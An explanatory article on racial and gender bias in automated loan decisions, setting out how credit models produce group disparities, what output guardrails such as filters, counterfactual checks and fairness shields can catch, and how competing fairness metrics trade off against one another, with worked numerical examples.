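# Bias in automated loan decisions, and whether output guardrails can prevent it

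## How is a loan decided by computer, and what is an output guardrail?

Automated lending is the use of computer models to approve, deny and price loans. A model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely they are to repay, and the lender bases its decision on that estimate. Lenders have used simple statistical formulas for this for decades. Many now use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past loans, and researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Any of these methods can leave people of one race or sex worse off, even when the lender does not intend it and the model never receives race or sex as an input.

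One proposed remedy is an output guardrail, a check that reads, blocks or changes the model's output before it takes effect. How much it can help depends on where unfairness enters the loan decision, which can happen at several points.

### One application, start to finish

A hypothetical US home buyer earns $71,000 a year, wants to borrow 95% of the home's value, and would spend 48% of income on debt payments, including the new mortgage. These figures are the medians among people who were denied a home purchase loan in 2024, according to *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026). The two economists, at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used the mortgage application records that US lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA).

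A mortgage applicant first gives the lender details of income, employment, assets and debts. The lender looks mainly at credit history (usually as a FICO score, a number that summarises past borrowing), the debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, job stability and cash reserves. Most large lenders then run the file through an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each supply one. The system returns a recommendation such as "Approve" or "Refer", and a person may still make the final decision. For a credit card or a small personal loan, the output is more often just a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff.

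Mortgage denials also jump at a cutoff. García and Garriga found that denial rates stay at around 8% to 10% as the debt-to-income ratio rises from 20% to 50%. At 50% they jump by 15 to 17 percentage points, and above 60% lenders deny more than four in five applications. The buyer at 48% owes about $2,840 of a $5,917 monthly income, so another $120 a month would put them over the 50% line. Rising interest rates pushed many applicants over it this way, and the overall denial rate rose from 12.2% in 2021 to 15.7% in 2023.

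If the lender approves a loan, it sets a price, which can differ between groups even where their approval rates match. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, reports in *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024) that Black borrowers with purchase loans paid a slightly lower median interest rate than non-Hispanic White borrowers (6.5% against 6.625%) but much higher median upfront loan costs ($8,464 against $5,911). Part of the difference in costs arises because Black applicants more often use loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which had median costs of $11,368, about twice those of an ordinary conventional loan.

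If the lender denies the loan, it must send an adverse action notice stating the reasons. Lenders also report up to four reasons for each mortgage denial in the HMDA data. The most common is the debt-to-income ratio, cited in 35% of denials. In the US, Regulation B, which CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises, protects applicants from discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", from the standards of creditworthiness to the collection of the debt.

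### Scorecards, learned models and language models

A scorecard is the oldest and plainest kind of credit model. It gives points for each fact about the applicant, say 40 for a clean two-year payment record and 15 for five years in the same job, and adds them up. The points usually come from a logistic regression on past loans, which fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance of repayment, each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is the weight that best fits the record of who repaid. Anyone can read off how much each fact counted.

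Machine-learned credit models start from the same kind of record but don't simply add up weighted inputs. Gradient boosting, a common method, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A high debt load can then count heavily against someone new in a job but hardly at all against someone with large savings. The model still produces a number, so the lender can keep the same cutoff and later steps. However, the lender can no longer easily read the weights and needs separate tools to estimate which inputs drove a given score.

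A language model reads text and writes text in reply. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on mortgage decisions. They gave each model a message with eight facts, including income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and two figures about the neighbourhood, plus the nine standard denial reasons. The model had to answer in two lines, one for the decision and one for the numbers of any reasons. That answer contains no score, so the lender has no cutoff to move unless it also asks for a number or reads off the probability that the model gives to the word "approve". Unlike the other two kinds, a general-purpose language model has also not learned from the lender's own record of who repaid.

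The broadest recent survey of AI use by financial firms is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional institutions. Of these, 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. That figure counts a firm with one small pilot the same as a bank that scores every customer, so it is weak evidence of how many loans AI decides. Generative AI, which includes language models, was in use at 71% of firms, but that figure covers any purpose, and the most common uses of AI were internal, such as process automation and software engineering.

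Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank met 13 of the banks it supervises for its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Ten used AI for credit scoring, mostly beside or in place of older tools. None used generative AI for it, which the banks attributed to development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. Those ten made up about two thirds of the large banks that had reported AI credit scoring in live use, which implies only about fifteen in all. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI for something and 55% use general-purpose or agentic AI in dealings with consumers. The common uses it lists for AI in those dealings are fraud alerts, help for call-centre staff and digital assistants, but not credit decisions.

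Less data is available for the US. Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024, most of them through outside vendors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since told lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Based on the available data, lenders use scorecards and machine-learned models to make loan decisions, and use language models mostly for tasks surrounding those decisions. The European evidence is over a year old, though, and these practices could be changing quickly.

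### Four legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids a lender to discriminate: a bank may not charge a woman more because she is a woman. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of such a trait, or because of a stand-in for it. A lender that wants a credit score of 700 from Black applicants and 660 from White ones is doing this. Disparate impact needs no such difference in the rule. It arises when a neutral-looking rule burdens one protected group more without sufficient justification, as when a lender refuses all mortgages under $150,000, shuts out most buyers in a city's Black neighbourhoods, and saves next to nothing by it. (US regulators narrowed the legal force of this second idea in April 2026.)

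A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic. Neighbourhood is the standard loan example, because US cities remain so segregated that an address carries a good deal of information about race. A lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black applicants commits disparate treatment. If it uses postcodes because they help predict default, that raises, at most, a question of disparate impact.

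### What the denial rates show

Outcomes differ a lot by race. The CFPB's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* gives the figures in the first column below, which cover conventional loans (those without government insurance or guarantee) to people buying a home to live in. The other two columns come from the CFPB's longer report on the same year and add government-backed loans and refinancing.

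| Applicants, 2023 | Conventional purchase loans denied | All purchase loans denied | All refinance loans denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.6% | 17.1% | 43.5% |
| Hispanic White | 12.0% | 12.7% | 36.9% |
| Asian | 9.0% | 9.7% | 32.9% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 5.8% | 6.8% | 27.0% |

*Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025), from the National Consumer Law Center, shows the same pattern in every year from 2004 to 2024 for mortgages of all purposes. The denial rate for Black applicants swung with the economy, from 49.4% in 2008 to 21.7% in 2021, but it stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 times the rate for White applicants.

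A gap like this does not by itself show discrimination, because the groups do not apply with the same finances and the public records leave out much of what lenders look at. The largest omission is the credit score. Among people who got a purchase loan in 2023, the CFPB puts the median score at 698 for Black borrowers and 754 for non-Hispanic White borrowers. That difference probably explains some of the gap in denials. Credit scores cannot explain every difference in the table, though, because Asian borrowers had the highest median, 763, and lenders still denied Asian applicants more often than White ones. The CFPB notes that regulators generally look at information beyond HMDA data before they reach a finding about a lender.

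García and Garriga examined how much of the gap the public data can explain. They found raw denial rates of 27.2% for Black applicants and 12.1% for White applicants for 2018 to 2024. (Both are well above the CFPB's figures, probably in part because the CFPB excludes manufactured homes.) When they compared applicants with similar finances at the same lender, 7.8 of the 15.1 percentage points remained. The published version, *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (2026), attributes at most 41% of the gap to characteristics in the data, while the introduction to the working paper gives 30%. The rest could reflect credit scores, savings and job histories that the records omit, or different treatment of similar people, and these data cannot separate the two.

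Denial rates can also understate a gap. The CFPB's method leaves out applications that the applicant withdrew or never completed, and *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have an incomplete application.

### The forms an output guardrail can take

Software engineers mostly use the term "guardrail" for filters on chatbots, and the British government's GOV.UK Chat has a well-documented one. Its developers explain in *Output guardrails* (2024) that testers had provoked bad answers, and that the team did not believe better instructions would prevent them. A second call to a language model therefore checks each answer, and the user gets an error message if the answer fails. The team worried most about false alarms, which would block good answers. A lender could filter its denial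 letters in the same way. The filter would stop a letter that mentions the applicant's nationality but pass one that gives "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason, however the model had arrived at the denial.

A check on a single decision compares the output with the applicant's file. If the stated reason for a denial is too much debt but the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 25%, something is wrong. A more ambitious version builds a counterfactual pair, which is two applications that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic. It runs the model on both and holds the decision back if the answers don't match.

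A person can also do the check. Banks told the ECB that humans remain central to credit scoring and that models only support them, except on some small retail loans. But the banks meant different things by this, and at some of them a human only explained the decision to customers who asked. That kind of "human in the loop" is not an output guardrail, because the decision has already taken effect.

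Moving the cutoff is also a guardrail. It is a form of post-processing, which means changing a model's scores, cutoffs or decisions without retraining the model. Suppose a lender denies everyone who scores under 660. Lowering the cutoff to 640 approves more people, and the group with the most applicants between the two scores benefits most. The lender could also set a separate cutoff for each group, which gives it finer control but conflicts with the law on disparate treatment.

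Finally, a program can monitor the whole series of decisions. One version, which researchers call a fairness shield, counts outcomes by group and overrides some decisions to keep the difference within a limit. If the limit is ten points and the lender has approved 60 of its last 100 White applicants but only 45 of its last 100 Black ones, the shield starts changing denials of Black applicants to approvals. It could also limit differences in measures other than approval rates. The shield needs data on each applicant's group. Mortgage lenders collect race for their HMDA reports, yet García and Garriga had usable entries for only about 85% of applications, and for most other consumer credit Regulation B restricts lenders from asking.

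Other remedies act before the model answers. One is to give the model an instruction. In one version of their test, Agarwal and colleagues told their models that neighbourhood make-up must not influence the decision. Such an instruction does not check whether the model complied. Another remedy is to retrain the model with new data or a new training goal. The GOV.UK team considered training a custom model but decided against it, and noted that they would therefore have no evidence on how the two approaches compare.

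An audit examines the training data, the model or its past decisions, and it doesn't help the applicants concerned until somebody acts on the findings. A guardrail may use the same test as an audit. Agarwal and colleagues were conducting an audit when they ran 8,373 counterfactual pairs made from applications that real lenders had already denied. The same test would be a guardrail if a lender ran one such pair on a new application and held the decision letter until it saw both answers.

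## How does a credit model come to disadvantage a group?

To build a credit model, a lender chooses a set of past applications, the facts about each applicant to use as inputs, and a target for the model to learn to predict. Any of these choices can disadvantage a group, but an output guardrail can catch the problem only if there is evidence of it in the score, decision or price.

### Past decisions as the target

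The simplest target is the lender's own past decisions. Suppose the underwriters, the staff who decide on applications, used to ask for stronger files from Black applicants than from White ones. A model trained to reproduce their decisions matches them best by doing the same. If the lender has removed race from the data, the model can still come close by scoring down the neighbourhoods where underwriters denied more people. (Language models may also pick up associations like this from general text.)

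How much bias a model would copy from past lending decisions depends on when those decisions were made. Munnell and colleagues (1996) found that in the early 1990s mortgage lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar files. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, ran a comparable test on confidential HMDA data from 2018 and 2019, which include credit scores. They found that among applicants with similar scores, debts, loan-to-value ratios and automated recommendations, Black applicants were denied 2 points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. García and Garriga's gap of 7.8 points, which they estimated without credit scores, is therefore probably much too high as a measure of different treatment.

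Even the 2-point gap may be too high. Bhutta and colleagues found almost no gap at the most lenient lenders and a larger one at strict lenders. That pattern makes sense if strict lenders also weigh factors missing from the data, such as savings, and minority applicants are weaker on those factors on average.

A model trained on recent mortgage decisions would therefore probably copy little disparate treatment, but it would still copy lenders' other habits. Lenders often set stricter standards than the automated underwriting systems do. These standards can disadvantage minority applicants more, and may not be fully justified when the government carries most of the credit risk. Regulators watch mortgages unusually closely, so the gap may not be as small for other kinds of loan.

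A single denial from a biased credit model looks like any other, because the stated reason can be true of the applicant even if the model would have approved a White applicant with the same file.

### Repayment is known only for approved applicants

Most credit models predict repayment rather than underwriters' decisions, so they don't copy the underwriters directly. But a lender learns whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. This problem, called selective labels, can affect most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender. In 2012, LendingClub received 390,644 applications that were either rejected or became loans with a known outcome, and only 53,367 of them (14%) became loans. The records also give different loan amounts for the two groups. For rejected applicants they give the amount requested, but for borrowers they give the amount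 after any reduction by the lender.

The missing outcomes can mislead a model in either direction. Suppose 100 applicants from one neighbourhood have credit scores near 620, and 70 of them would repay. The lender approves only the ten with the most savings, and nine of them repay. Because the lender does not record savings, a model trained on this data would estimate a 90% repayment rate for all such applicants, when the true rate is 70%. If the lender instead approves none of them, the model has to estimate their repayment rate from other borrowers. If that estimate is too low, the lender also denies the next applicants and never makes the loans that would correct it.

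Lenders can use statistical methods called reject inference to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such method using data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted. The paper concludes that the data are insufficient to determine the quantity the method is supposed to correct for. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model, reject inference can raise the model's accuracy while sharply reducing its recall, the share of relevant cases it identifies.

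Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to property records and a marketing database, and inferred race from names and addresses. This let them see whether rejected mortgage applicants fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

Another test used the timing of government examinations of how well banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in these areas just before an examination. If that produces, for example, ten extra loans and three extra defaults, the default rate among applicants who only just get approved is 30%. For refinance loans, the actual rate among such applicants was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If banks had held minority applicants to a much higher standard, those who only just got approved should have defaulted less than their counterparts, but they didn't.

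Selective labels distort fairness checks too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can accept people with similar repayment rates from each group while the groups as a whole remain unequally qualified. Approval rates don't have this problem, because the lender knows whom it approved and whom it rejected.

A predicted repayment chance of 0.72 looks the same whether it is based on 10,000 similar loans or on none, so a lender cannot detect the gap in the data from the output alone. The lender could flag applicants unlike anyone it has approved before, but this would require the training data and would not show whether their scores were too high or too low.

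### What remains after the lender deletes race

A credit model can still get information about race from other inputs after race is removed. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, Black applicants default 4 percentage points more often because their families have less money to help in a bad month, which the files don't record. A northern postcode is 80% Black and a southern one is 10% Black. Default rates for identical files will then be 2.8 points higher in the north (70% of 4 points). A model that has the postcode but not race will use the postcode as a proxy for race and rate everyone in the north as about that much more likely to default, including White residents and Black residents with wealthy families.

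Other inputs can do the same. In its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, Massachusetts objected to the use of the average default rate at the applicant's college. However, an input can differ between groups and still get its weight in the model for reasons other than race. Missed payments, for example, predict default within every group. Blattner and Nelson found that machine-learned models could predict minority status from credit reports better than a simple logistic regression could. But they also cite a study by Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2012), which found that the usual credit-scoring variables do not serve as proxies for race.

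Removing proxies does not close the gap either. The automated underwriting systems for government-backed mortgages are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but Bhutta and colleagues found that they recommend approval less often for Black applicants than for White applicants, whose average credit score was over 40 points higher.

Sometimes removing race or sex from a model's inputs itself disadvantages a group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform that made its decisions without human involvement. The platform gave them every input to its model but not the resulting risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Their model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. If women default less than men with the same file, a model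 that cannot tell them apart assigns both the average risk, and women pay for some of the men's defaults. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups, so their loans were relatively cheap for their risk.

Coots and colleagues then added race and sex, estimated from names and addresses, to their model. Its AUC barely changed, rising from 0.665 to 0.667. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But approval rates rose by 1.5 percentage points for women and fell by 3 points for Black applicants. A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a group. The result also suggests that the other inputs carried only part of the information about race and sex, since otherwise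 adding race and sex would have changed nothing. US law would not let a lender use the second model.

A single score does not show whether a model uses a proxy for race, such as postcode, and neither do some comparisons. If race is not an input, changing only the applicant's race cannot change the score. Changing the postcode shows how much weight it has, but not whether that weight comes from race, house prices or local unemployment.

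### Too few examples, and thin files

A model also learns less about a group that is rare in its data. Suppose 200 of a lender's 10,000 past borrowers are seasonal farm workers, most of them Hispanic. Frequent job changes are a warning sign among the other 9,800 borrowers but normal for the farm workers. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its total error, and the farm workers contribute little to that total, so the model may treat their job changes as a warning sign too.

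If a credit model is less accurate for a smaller group because it has too few examples from that group, then giving the group more weight in training, or training a separate model for it, should help. Blattner and Nelson tried both on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. Neither had much effect on the difference in accuracy between groups, with either logistic regression or machine learning. A shortage of examples was therefore not the main problem there, although it could be at a lender with only a few hundred borrowers from some group.

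The main problem was noise in the credit records, which were less informative for some people. Blattner and Nelson found that the AUC of a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. These "thin" files, together with differences in past defaults and in the types of loan people held, explained roughly half of the difference in accuracy.

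Noise hurts even when the lender handles it correctly. Suppose applicants repay with an average chance of 0.70, and the files of two applicants both point to 0.90. A sensible lender moves only part of the way from the average towards what the file suggests:

estimate = average + w × (file − average)

The weight w is the share of the variation in files that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. If w is 0.9 for an applicant with a long credit history and 0.5 for one with a short history, their estimates are 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.88 and 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80. A cutoff of 0.85 approves only the applicant with the long history. The second row below shows the same calculation for two applicants with weak files.

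| What the file points to | Estimate with a long history | Estimate with a short history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A short history helps people with weak files. With a cutoff of 0.55, the lender would approve the weak applicant with the short history and deny the one with the long history. Noise reduces a group's approvals mainly when the cutoff is above the average, so that applicants need strong evidence to be approved. That seems to fit the mortgage market Blattner and Nelson studied, where lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others.

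Blattner and Nelson's economic model of lending applies the same weighting rule to the log-odds of default. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. If the noise for the applicant with the short history were larger by that ratio, the weight would be about 0.65 and the estimate 0.83, still under the cutoff. When they simulated a market with equally precise scores for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer denials of people whose true risk was acceptable. For low-income applicants, the approval gap narrowed by only 0.8 points.

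A large follow-up by Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), *Credit Access in the United States*, gives reason for caution about this. It linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among those who did not fall seriously behind on any debt in the next four years, Black people had scores 71 points lower on average than White people. Good Black borrowers were thus harder to recognise, as Blattner and Nelson's account would suggest. But among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind in those four years. Bakker and colleagues conclude that more accurate scores would widen the racial gap in scores.

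These results can both be right. Blattner and Nelson assume a lender that already knows each group's average risk. More precise scores then only help the lender distinguish between applicants within a group, and more of the strong ones clear the cutoff. Bakker and colleagues describe scores that ignore group membership, so correcting them would partly mean lowering the average score for Black people. Which effect is larger depends on how much lenders already learn from information outside the credit score. Bakker and colleagues also question where thin files come from. By age 25, 69% of Black adults already had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 31% of White adults, and the lack of credit that follows may partly explain the thin files.

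An output can contain slight evidence of noise. A denial letter may give a short credit history as the reason, which shows that the file was thin but not that thin files are more common in one group. The estimate of 0.80 alone shows even less, since someone with a long history whose file points to 0.81 could just as easily receive it.

### More flexible models

Machine learning can find finer differences between applicants than a scorecard can, and those differences may correlate with group membership. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learned models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. They attributed this mainly to the flexible model's better fit to real relationships between the inputs and default,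 rather than to triangulation, in which the model infers a borrower's race from a combination of other inputs.

A credit model can disadvantage a group without guessing anyone's race. In a simple example, an old scorecard puts 100 White and 100 Black applicants in one band and gives them all a repayment chance of 0.79. A new model splits the band by savings, with 0.90 for applicants with large savings and 0.70 for the rest. If 60 of the White applicants and 30 of the Black applicants have large savings, the average estimate rises to 0.82 for the White applicants and falls to 0.76 for the Black applicants. A lender that sets interest rates by risk will now charge the Black applicants more on average.

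The effect on approvals depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.75, the old scorecard approved everyone in the band, and the new model approves only the 60 and the 30. With a cutoff of 0.85, the old scorecard approved nobody in the band, so both groups gain, though White applicants gain more. If most people in a band just below the cutoff are Black, splitting it can narrow the overall gap in approvals. This may be why later papers draw different lessons from *Predictably Unequal?*. Blattner and Nelson cite an early draft as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups, while Bhutta and colleagues cite the published version as evidence that better prediction could slightly reduce gaps in denials.

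Checking a single output won't reveal the problem, because the new model's estimate for that person is usually more accurate than the old model's. The only way to detect the change is to run both models on the same applicants and compare the results by group.

### When the target is profit

Lenders want profit, which depends only partly on repayment, and the way they measure it can bias their decisions against a group. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) studied a high-cost UK lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random, and compared the examiners to estimate the profit from applicants who were only just approved. The study found significant bias against immigrant and older applicants on the lender's preferred measure, long-run profit, because the lender was missing profitable loans to them. It found no such bias on the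 short-run measure the lender used to judge its examiners. The examiners were people, but a model trained on the short-run measure would probably repeat their mistake, even if it predicted that measure perfectly.

A model built to maximise profit can also charge some people more for the same risk. Take a one-year loan of $10,000 that costs the lender 8% in funding and expected losses. The lender earns $300 if it charges 11% and $600 if it charges 14%. Two applicants are equally likely to repay, and each would accept 11% nine times in ten, for an expected profit of $270. At 14%, an applicant in a town with one bank still accepts eight times in ten, which raises the expected profit to $480. An applicant with several other offers accepts only twice in ten, which lowers it to $120. The model will therefore charge the first applicant 14% and the second 11%. If Black applicants more often live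 in towns with one bank, they will pay more on average.

According to Coots and colleagues, US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for lending disparities and have rejected "market forces", so pricing of this kind would probably be illegal where it produces gaps between groups. They also checked whether differences in shopping around could explain the profit gaps at the online lender they studied. When they estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for, loans to women still earned more than loans to men, and loans to Black borrowers still earned the least.

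A check can detect this kind of pricing from a single output if the lender estimates risk separately from price. It can calculate the rate that the risk alone would justify and stop an offer of 14% to someone whose risk justifies 11%. If one model sets the price directly from the application, the check needs a separate estimate of risk, and any error in that estimate carries over into the check.

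## Which measures show whether decisions are fair, and can they all be met?

Most of the problems in the last section become visible only when groups are compared. There are several ways to compare them, and a lender can pass one comparison and fail another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they cannot all hold at once.

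Suppose groups A and B each send a lender 1,000 applications. In group A, 800 applicants would repay. The lender's model approves 720 of them, plus 60 of the 200 who would default. In group B, 600 would repay. The model approves 480 of them, plus 80 of the 400 who would default. The share of a group that would repay is its base rate, which is 80% for A and 60% for B.

| Measure | Rate that should match across groups | Group A | Group B |
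|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(approved) | 780/1,000 = 78% | 560/1,000 = 56% |
| Equal opportunity | P(approved, given would repay) | 720/800 = 90% | 480/600 = 80% |
| Equalised odds | the rate above, and also P(approved, given would default) | 60/200 = 30% | 80/400 = 20% |
| Equal default rates among the approved | P(defaults, given approved) | 60/780 = 7.7% | 80/560 = 14.3% |

### Equal approval rates

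Demographic parity protects a group's access to credit, whatever the reason for the gap. It needs no data on repayment, so errors in those data cannot distort it. The four-fifths ratio is a looser version that comes from US employment practice. It divides one group's approval rate by the other's and treats a result under 0.8 as a warning:

P(approved in B) / P(approved in A) = 0.56 / 0.78 = 0.72

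In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for equal proportions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two objections to it that Dwork and colleagues had made earlier. First, a lender could choose carefully in group A, approve 780 people at random in group B, and pass the test. Second, a perfect model would fail, because approving exactly the people who would repay would give approval rates of 80% and 60%, a ratio of 0.75, which is under four-fifths.

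### Equal treatment of people who would repay

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds instead. Equal opportunity requires a lender to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in each group. The lender in the example fails this test because it turns down 20% of such applicants in group B and 10% in group A. Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates for applicants who would default.

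A perfect model passes both tests. Hardt and colleagues also argue that these measures put the cost of poor prediction on the lender. If the model is bad at recognising good borrowers in group B, the lender has to give up some profit to meet the measures, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group.

The best-known dispute over error rates comes from criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reports that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 23% of White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate in each group. Other critics of ProPublica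 pointed out that the scores were calibrated.

### What an approval or a score means

Northpointe's measure, applied to loans, requires approved borrowers in each group to default at the same rate. If one group's approved borrowers default less often, the lender may have held that group to a higher standard. Audits of real lenders use a version of this comparison. By this measure, the lender in the example seems too lenient towards group B, although it seems too strict by the equal opportunity measure.

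Calibration looks at the score before the lender applies a cutoff. It requires that

P(repays, given score s, in A) = P(repays, given score s, in B) = s

Suppose the model in the example gives only four scores, and the lender approves everyone above 0.75:

| Score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Share who would repay, in both groups | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 600 | 200 | 96% | Approve |
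| 0.80 | 180 | 360 | 80% | Approve |
| 0.40 | 180 | 160 | 40% | Deny |
| 0.20 | 40 | 280 | 20% | Deny |

These scores produce the decisions above. The model is perfectly calibrated and the lender uses the same cutoff for everyone, yet the decisions fail all four measures in the first table. Approved borrowers in B default more often only because most of them scored 0.80, while most of those in A scored 0.96.

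Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration counts as a kind of fairness. If a score of 0.80 meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 70% in the other, anyone using the score would have an incentive to treat the two groups differently.

However, calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank can discriminate with a calibrated score by deliberately leaving out information, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Suppose everyone in group B lives in one neighbourhood and the bank scores people by neighbourhood alone. Everyone in B then gets a score of 0.60, which is correct on average, and the bank denies them all, including the 600 who would repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

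### Measures for one person

Group averages can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). It requires that similar applicants get similar chances:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the loan, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) lists x's chance of each outcome, and D is the distance between two such lists. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary cutoff breaks this rule because the chance of approval jumps from 0% just below it to 100% just above it.

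The main difficulty is defining d, the measure of how much two applicants differ. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes this as no simple task. A lender that counts postcode as a relevant difference can treat applicants from two neighbourhoods very differently and still satisfy the fairness measure.

Kusner and colleagues proposed another measure in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It compares each applicant with the person they would have been in another group:

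P(approved, for this applicant) = P(approved, for this applicant had their group been different)

Counterfactual fairness goes further than a counterfactual pair because it also changes whatever else in the file the applicant's race affected. Suppose a lender denies a Black applicant because of small savings. If the lender changes only the name on the file, the decision stays the same, and the model passes the pair test. But suppose the savings are small because discrimination kept the applicant's parents poor. If the applicant had been white, they would have had larger savings and gotten the loan, so the model fails the test of counterfactual fairness.

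Kusner and colleagues argue that purely statistical measures cannot address how unfairness arises. Hardt and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own measures. They proved that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics. But to use counterfactual fairness, a lender needs a causal model of how race affects savings, address and everything else in the file, and it can't determine from lending records alone which causal model is right.

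### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The group measures constrain each other arithmetically. A group's base rate is p. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers that the lender approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters it approves. Precision (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Out of N applicants, the lender approves TPR × p × N who repay and FPR × (1 − p) × N who default. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

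FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In group A this is 4 × (60/720) × 0.90 = 0.30, and in group B it is 1.5 × (80/480) × 0.80 = 0.20, as in the first table.

The term p / (1 − p) is 4 in one group and 1.5 in the other, and the lender cannot change that by moving a cutoff. If the groups match on two of the other three quantities, they must differ on the remaining one. Suppose the lender leaves its decisions on group B alone and changes those on group A to match:

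| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Default rate among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, unchanged | 80% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Group A, if it matches B on defaulters approved and default rate | 30% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Group A, if it matches B on repayers approved and default rate | 80% | 53.3% | 14.3% |
| Group A, if it matches B on repayers and defaulters approved | 80% | 20% | 5.9% |

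The lender could match the default rate only by turning away most of A's good borrowers or approving over half of its bad ones. Chouldechova likewise suggests that it may sometimes be best to equalise the error rates and let precision differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for White defendants, while keeping precision equal, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%.

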